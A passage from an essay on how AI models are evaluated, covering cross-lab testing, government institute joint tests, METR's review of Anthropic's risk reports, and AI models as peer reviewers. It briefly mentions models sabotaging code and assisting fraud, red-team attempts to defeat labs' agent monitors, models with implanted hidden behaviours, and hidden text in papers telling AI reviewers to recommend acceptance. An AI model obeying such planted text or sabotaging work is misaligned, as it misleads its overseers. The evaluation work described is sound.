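The two companies don't appear to have repeated the exercise by early December 2026. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists the 2025 results but no second round up to July 2026. The companies did discuss another round. 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information, describes a legally binding agreement that would have given each company API access to the other's released models only. Both would have promised not to keep the other's data.

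OpenAI and Anthropic's talks about testing each other's AI reached the contract stage, but the companies abandoned the deal "for unknown reasons", according to coverage quoted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026). Ehsan, who writes for investors, suggests some obstacles. A tester learns where a rival's model breaks, and could use that model's answers to train a cheaper imitation. If a company released a model despite a rival's written warning, anyone who later sued the company could also use the warning as evidence.

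None of this explains why this deal failed, but the point about lawsuits suggests a reason for leniency. If a written warning is expensive to receive, two companies that each expect one could both gain by wording their warnings mildly.

A developer can also test a rival's released model without an agreement. In July 2026, Anthropic published case studies of several developers' models sabotaging code and assisting fraud, among other things. Such a tester hasn't promised anything in return, but has only the public's level of access, with the same safeguards in place. The rival may also withdraw that access. Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* reports that Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access shortly after the 2025 tests because of a dispute over terms of use. Both companies said the dispute was unrelated to the tests.

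### Joint tests by government institutes

Several governments have set up institutes to test AI models, and in November 2024 they formed an international network. That month, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the network's first joint exercise, testing Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. They examined the model's general knowledge, its ability to work in several languages, and whether it invented facts when answering from a supplied text. They found that small differences in method could change the results.

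In the second exercise, in early 2025, nine members led by Singapore tested two models in ten languages, including English, French, Kiswahili and Telugu. They translated more than 6,000 prompts covering privacy, crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks, and had both people and an AI model grade the answers. When they compared the two sets of grades, they found that the AI grader's reliability varied between languages.

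The third exercise, later in 2025, examined AI agents. Singapore led tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the United Kingdom led tests on cybersecurity. The institutes focused on problems with the tests rather than on the models' scores.

These exercises are closer to duplicate review, in which two panels assess the same paper, than to a direct exchange. The institutes test companies' models rather than each other's, so if Japan's institute reports a bad result for a model, Canada's loses nothing and has no reason to retaliate.

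When two institutes get different results on the same test, both look for the cause, and in doing so they examine each other's methods. But in the published exercises, no institute audits another's separate national work. Institutes could also agree because they share a mistake, such as using the same mistranslated prompt or the same grader that misjudges Telugu.

### One-way review by METR

METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, has no model of its own for developers to criticise in return, but it depends on them for access. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR says that its need for good working relationships affected the review. It seldom contested redactions, avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very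 relevant. METR still stands by its conclusions.

METR had also let any company leave the review silently before approving the use of its non-public information. If the company with the worst results had left, readers would have seen a report on the others without knowing that one was missing.

The company under review has sometimes been able to edit the evaluator's text. METR drafted a summary of its tests of Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, Anthropic had the chance to edit it, and METR approved the final version, according to the accompanying note on independence (METR, 2026).

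These arrangements haven't kept METR from finding fault. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated AI research. Among other problems, Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk. METR's *Updates* also lists two three-week attempts to defeat the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own AI agents, both of which found new vulnerabilities.

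METR took its closest look inside a developer that autumn. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's team spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, working the hours of 2.5 full-time employees. The team interviewed staff about 15 times and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power and AI use. At 40 hours a week, that is about 1,100 hours, compared with four for a typical first review at a journal. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let the team use its models for free.

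In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or three times. Readers can check only part of the reasoning because, METR says, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

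That reason is plausible, but the company could also use it to withhold evidence that is merely embarrassing, and outsiders can't tell which kind was withheld. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It used that right to publish a table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, adds that Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions.

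The same reason for secrecy limits what competitors can learn from testing each other. Anthropic could hardly show OpenAI data that it keeps out of public reports because OpenAI would find it too useful. Competitors can therefore check how each other's released models behave, but probably can't verify each other's claims about their own research.

### The August risk report

METR could make such a check because it had read both the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was a factor of just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a true figure above two plausible.

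METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR's own estimate from benchmark scores was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so the scores couldn't establish whether the true acceleration was above or below two. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

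METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. Someone who read only the public report could not have known how close the private estimate was to two.

This is one case, and we can't see the criticisms that METR or other evaluators decided not to make. Anthropic and OpenAI have also both reportedly sought significant control over what evaluators publish, because they were worried about trade secrets (Stan, 2026, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*).

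Two days after that article, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. In it, Anthropic also says evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate. Under that rule, a company can still decline to renew an evaluator's access.

### Leniency or rivalry?

Mutual testers may go easy on each other for the same reasons as traders on eBay, but competitors also gain from finding fault, like the artists who marked down rivals for the same exhibition. A simple calculation shows when each motive should be stronger.

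Suppose a harsh report costs the tested company L in lost business, and the tester picks up a share s of it. Suppose also that the report raises the chance of an equally damaging reply by r. The tester gains sL and expects to lose rL, so a purely self-interested company publishes when

s > r

If a harsh report makes a harsh reply 30 percentage points more likely, the tester gains from publishing one only if it wins more than 30% of the business the other company loses. It might do so if the two companies dominate the market. If those customers spread evenly over the tester and eight other developers, the tester would win only 11% and do better to stay quiet. Its share, s, could even be negative if a scandal at one company led to stricter rules for all of them.

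The calculation leaves out researchers who simply want to report what they found. The 2025 results fit that motive at least as well as the other two. Both companies published serious criticisms, which is evidence against complete leniency, but they also published things that helped a competitor, which pure rivalry would have discouraged.

Claude scored slightly worse than o3 and o4-mini on the main jailbreak test. OpenAI's staff read many of the failures and concluded that most of the gap came from mistakes by the automated grader. In one case, a simulated landlord wanted help discriminating against tenants. Claude Opus 4 instead listed lawful criteria for choosing them, and the grader counted this as a failure. A company determined to find fault could have left the mistake in, but either an honest or a friendly tester would have corrected it.

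### Evidence that could settle it

Setting criteria beforehand would make it harder to hide an awkward result. Before seeing the other's model, each company could give a third party a list of its tests and the scores that would count as serious faults. Anyone could then check whether a test had been left out of the final report. In 2025, OpenAI used existing tests with few changes, which left less room to tailor them to Claude, but it still chose which ones to run.

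The criteria might be poor. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control. She also points out that companies don't make standardised claims about risk that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute. But even imperfect criteria would show whether a tester had changed its standards after seeing whose model failed.

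Seeding flaws would measure leniency more directly. A third party could train hidden faults into some models, leave others sound, and tell the testers that some came from their partner and the rest from an unrelated developer. If a tester reported 60 of 100 faults in the models it thought were the unrelated developer's but only 35 of 100 in those it thought were its partner's, that would be good evidence of leniency. With only 20 faults in each group, the same percentages could easily be due to chance. The sound models would reveal the opposite bias, since a hostile tester would report more faults in them when it thought they were a rival's.

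Anthropic has already built AuditBench, a set of 56 models with implanted behaviours, to evaluate methods of finding hidden behaviours. Using such models to compare testers would be harder, because an experienced tester might recognise from a model's writing style which company made it. The third party would probably need both companies' help to disguise the models convincingly.

A public institute or METR could also repeat a random sample of each company's tests with the same access. If it found many more failures than the company had reported, that would mean the company had been lenient or careless, and the company's records of the original tests might show which. OpenAI suggested that the American and British institutes could help standardise the software for such tests, and Anthropic released some of its test materials for others to use. Repeating the tests can't reveal a weakness that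 neither company looked for, so the third party would also need to run tests of its own.

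## AI models as reviewers

Most of the arrangements described so far have too few people who can check the work. AI models might relieve the shortage, since one can read a paper and comment on it in about a minute for less than a dollar. How much they help depends on which problems they catch, and on whether people still check the work after a model has reviewed it.

### Automated feedback at ICLR 2025

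The largest experiment used a model to comment on people's reviews instead of reviewing the papers. In *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) describe a system they ran at the ICLR 2025 conference, built on Claude Sonnet 3.5, an Anthropic model from June 2024. The system looked for vague criticisms, questions that the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. Reviewers received private suggestions about an hour after submitting a review and could ignore them.

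The researchers randomly selected 22,467 reviews for feedback and kept 22,364 as a control group. The system found nothing to improve in 2,692 of the selected reviews, and its feedback on another 829 failed automated quality tests, so 18,946 received suggestions. Reviewers revised 26.6% of these, compared with 9.4% of the control group. That comparison slightly exaggerates the effect, because only the control group still includes reviews that were already well written. Reviewers revised at least 22.4% of all the selected reviews, so the feedback raised the revision rate by at least 13 percentage points.

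The other effects were small:

| | With feedback | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Average words added before authors saw the review | 21 | 7 |
| Average length of authors' replies, in words | 855 | 807 |
| Average length of reviewers' answers, in words | 116 | 110 |
| Reviewers who changed a score after authors replied | 31.7% | 30.6% |
| Papers accepted | 32.3% | 30.8% |

The difference in acceptance could easily be due to chance. Reviewers who revised after receiving feedback added 80 words on average, but early submitters were more likely to revise and may have been more conscientious anyway. The 14-word difference between the randomized groups is a fairer measure of the feedback's effect.

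Two AI researchers compared 100 revised reviews with the originals, without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89 times. Thakkar and colleagues had picked reviews that adopted most of the suggestions, which probably explains part of the preference. Length probably explains part of it too, since raters at NeurIPS preferred reviews that had been padded without adding information.

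None of these measures shows whether reviewers found more flaws in the papers. The designers had told the system not to suggest new criticisms, and it rarely pointed out misunderstandings because it had to be certain of them and quote the relevant passage. In one published example, a reviewer had asked how a method performed on Llama, a family of AI models. After the feedback pointed to the paper's table of results for Llama 2, the reviewer asked instead about Llama 3 on a particular dataset. This change removed the evidence that the reviewer had probably overlooked the table. Polishing a careless review can therefore make the carelessness harder to recognise, which lowers the chance of detection, *a*, in the inequality.

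The feedback cost only about 50 cents a review, but it gave reviewers more to read. A system like this might improve reviews, but it doesn't reduce the number that people have to write.

### Flaws that someone can confirm

Models save more labour when they look for flaws themselves. In Shah and colleagues' conference test, GPT-4 consistently found a planted error that nearly all the human reviewers missed. Kim and colleagues mention that the journal TMLR has since used models to detect flaws during review.

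A model can miss a real flaw or raise a false alarm, and the two errors have different consequences. Suppose 100 of 1,000 papers have a serious flaw. A model catches 60 of them and wrongly flags 10% of the 900 sound papers, so it flags 150 papers, of which only 40% are flawed. If a person can confirm or dismiss each flag in half an hour, checking them all takes 75 hours. Reviewing every paper at four hours each would take 4,000 hours.

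The 850 unflagged papers still include 40 flawed ones, and nobody can find those by spending half an hour on each paper. A flag identifies the passage to check, while a report of no errors gives the person checking nowhere to start. A model's objections are therefore more useful than its approval. If people would have caught 60% of the 40 flawed papers but stop reading the unflagged ones, 24 more flawed papers get through.

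The same reasoning applies to code and official answers. A maintainer can often test a reported vulnerability by running the attack, and HLE-Verified used models to find suspicious exam questions for experts to examine. The false-alarm rate depends heavily on who defines a flaw, which is partly why curl's maintainers had a much lower opinion of Anthropic's reports than the outside security firms did.

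### Judging research

Models can also do well at research when they can learn from experiments whether an idea worked. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave 20 models eight open-ended AI research problems. Each model designed experiments, and a separate program ran them and reported the results. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt on each problem (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). In Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, AI agents significantly reduced ten kinds of bad model behaviour, such as deception, that public benchmarks already measure.

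In both cases, a bad idea produced a bad result and the model could try something else. A reviewer of a research proposal has no result to learn from. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could predict which of two AI safety proposals an experienced researcher would prefer.

Ten researchers scored 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Four of them read each proposal alone, then discussed it with a partner and could change their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher scored at least two points apart on a five-point scale, with strong confidence. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the proposal that researcher scored higher in 60% of pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate that other experts would do so in 77%.

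The 60% score is weak evidence of any ability. A model that guessed would score 50% on average, with a standard error of about five points on 92 pairs. Baig and colleagues tested 19 models, and the best of 19 independent guessers would score about 60%. Fable 5's improvement with effort, from 48% at its lowest setting to 60% at its highest, is somewhat more encouraging. It improved by the same amount in a harder version where it scored one proposal at a time, but both versions used the same pairs, so the second result isn't independent confirmation.

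The experts' 77% describes how well people agree on clear cases after a discussion. Baig and colleagues found that before discussion, researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time, which is about chance. Discussion and strong confidence raised this to 68%, and choosing pairs with a large gap in scores raised it further. The models had no discussion partner, and an expert reading alone might do little better than they did. More time might also have helped the researchers, who had about ten minutes per proposal, including the discussion.

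A model can also agree with experts and still be wrong. Nobody carried out the proposed projects to see which were more useful.

*SoundnessBench* (2026) shows that a model can approve proposals almost indiscriminately. LLaMA-3.3-70B, an open model from 2024, recognised every proposal that experts considered sound but only 5.4% of those they considered weak. A harsher prompt raised the share of weak proposals it recognised to 55.6% but lowered the share of sound ones to 74.4%.

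The published scores imply that experts considered about 74 in every 100 proposals weak, which gives these results:

| Per 100 proposals | Standard prompt | Harsher prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Weak proposals approved | 70 of 74 | 33 of 74 |
| Sound proposals approved | 26 of 26 | 19 of 26 |
| Share of approved proposals that were sound | 27% | 37% |

With the standard prompt, a proposal the model approved was barely more likely to be sound than the 26% average for all proposals. The harsher prompt made approval more informative, but the model then rejected a quarter of the good proposals. Newer models may do much better, but anyone using a model as a reviewer should still test it on weak proposals as well as good ones, since a model that approves everything would score perfectly on the good ones.

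### Reviewers that miss the same flaws

Adding more reviewers can compensate for an unreliable one, but only if they don't all miss the same flaws. If three reviewers each miss 30% of flaws and their mistakes are independent, together they miss 2.7% (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). If the three are copies of one model and all miss the same flaws, together they still miss 30%.

Different models probably miss some of the same flaws, but not all. Suppose 20% of flaws are invisible to every model, and each model independently misses one in eight of the rest. Each model then misses 30% of flaws. Three models together miss 20.2%, and a hundred would still miss 20%. One model and one person who each miss 30% would together miss only 9%, if their mistakes are independent. Adding a person who reads the paper can therefore catch more flaws than adding any number of models, even if the person is no better than one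 of them.

TASTE has an example of a weakness shared by AI reviewers. Each proposal answered a question about AI safety, and the instructions told both researchers and models not to focus on how well it answered the question. The models still gave the question too much weight when both proposals in a pair answered the same one. Removing the question raised their accuracy on these pairs by 17 percentage points, though there were only 18 pairs. A vote among models with the same bias wouldn't have corrected it.

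There is some evidence that a model and a person notice different things. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) cites a study by Liang and colleagues that compared GPT-4's comments with human reviews. On average, 31% of the points overlapped for papers in Nature journals and 39% for ICLR papers, about the same as the overlap between two human reviewers. But this measures which points reviewers raised, not which flaws they missed. A comment that appears in only one review may be a valuable discovery or a mistake, and "needs more experiments" can appear in both even if neither reviewer checked much.

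Planted flaws would better measure how much two models' mistakes overlap. Suppose each model misses 30 of 100 planted flaws. If their mistakes are independent, they should miss about nine of the same flaws. If they miss 25 of the same flaws, the second model finds only five of the 30 that the first one missed, so it adds little as a second reviewer.

Authors could also cause the same mistake in many models at once. A dishonest author could copy the trick ICML's organisers used to catch reviewers, and hide text in the paper that instructs models to recommend acceptance. Models might resist that more often than a harmless request to include a phrase, and conferences can scan papers for hidden text. But if the trick works on one copy of a model, it will probably work on the others. Three human reviewers reading the printed page would not see the hidden text.

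### Approving what a model wrote

The calculation that combined a model with a person assumed that the person reads the paper independently. If Maria sees the model's report first and approves whatever the model approves, she also misses everything it misses.

At ICLR, reviewers left nearly three-quarters of the reviews that received feedback from a model essentially unchanged. Those who revised adopted about two-thirds of the suggestions, according to a count by the same model that wrote them. In one published example, the reviewer copied two questions word for word from the feedback into the original comment.

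The system's design made inaction fairly harmless, because a reviewer who ignored the suggestions still submitted their own review. If a model writes the first draft and a person has to approve it, a person who approves it without checking submits the model's judgment. The ICML reviews that contained the organisers' hidden phrases are the clearest record of people passing on a model's text, though some of those reviewers may have read the text and seen nothing odd in the phrases.

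Kim and colleagues cite research from other fields in which AI assistance biased people's judgments or led them to over-rely on it, and other research in which it improved their decisions. They note that the balance of these effects in peer review is poorly understood. They also cite a survey of 48,340 people in which more than half of employees reported hiding their use of AI and presenting its output as their own. If reviewers do the same, organisers can't rely on disclosure to find out which reviews a person has checked.

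As models get better at drafting reviews, the people who check the drafts may be more tempted to approve them unread. Suppose a reviewer takes half an hour to check each draft and catches every serious mistake. If one draft in 20 contains such a mistake, he finds one for every ten hours of checking, on average. If one in 100 does, he needs 50 hours. Each check is then less likely to be useful, although the mistakes that remain may be just as harmful.

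Organisers could plant mistakes in some of the drafts and count how many Tom corrects. This would make him more likely to be caught and would also measure how carefully people check. They could also ask reviewers to record their own verdict before seeing the model's, which would keep the two verdicts more independent but save less time.

Supporters of machine review reply that it frees people for harder questions. frmsaul (2026) makes this case for AI safety research in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*. If models take over tasks with a measurable result, researchers can spend more time deciding what to measure and interpreting surprising results. The equivalent in peer review would be for models to check references and calculations while people judge whether the conclusions matter. The contrast between *TasteVal* and TASTE gives this division of labour some support, because models did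 better where experiments could correct them.

In a survey, ICML reviewers who used AI generally reported that it saved time and improved their reviews, but the survey doesn't show that they spent the saved time on harder questions. GitHub's automated reviewer left projects with more reviewing to do. Checking a proof and judging a result's importance may also be hard to separate. Reviewers often learn how important a result is by working through its proof, so they may judge this less well if they leave the proof to a model.
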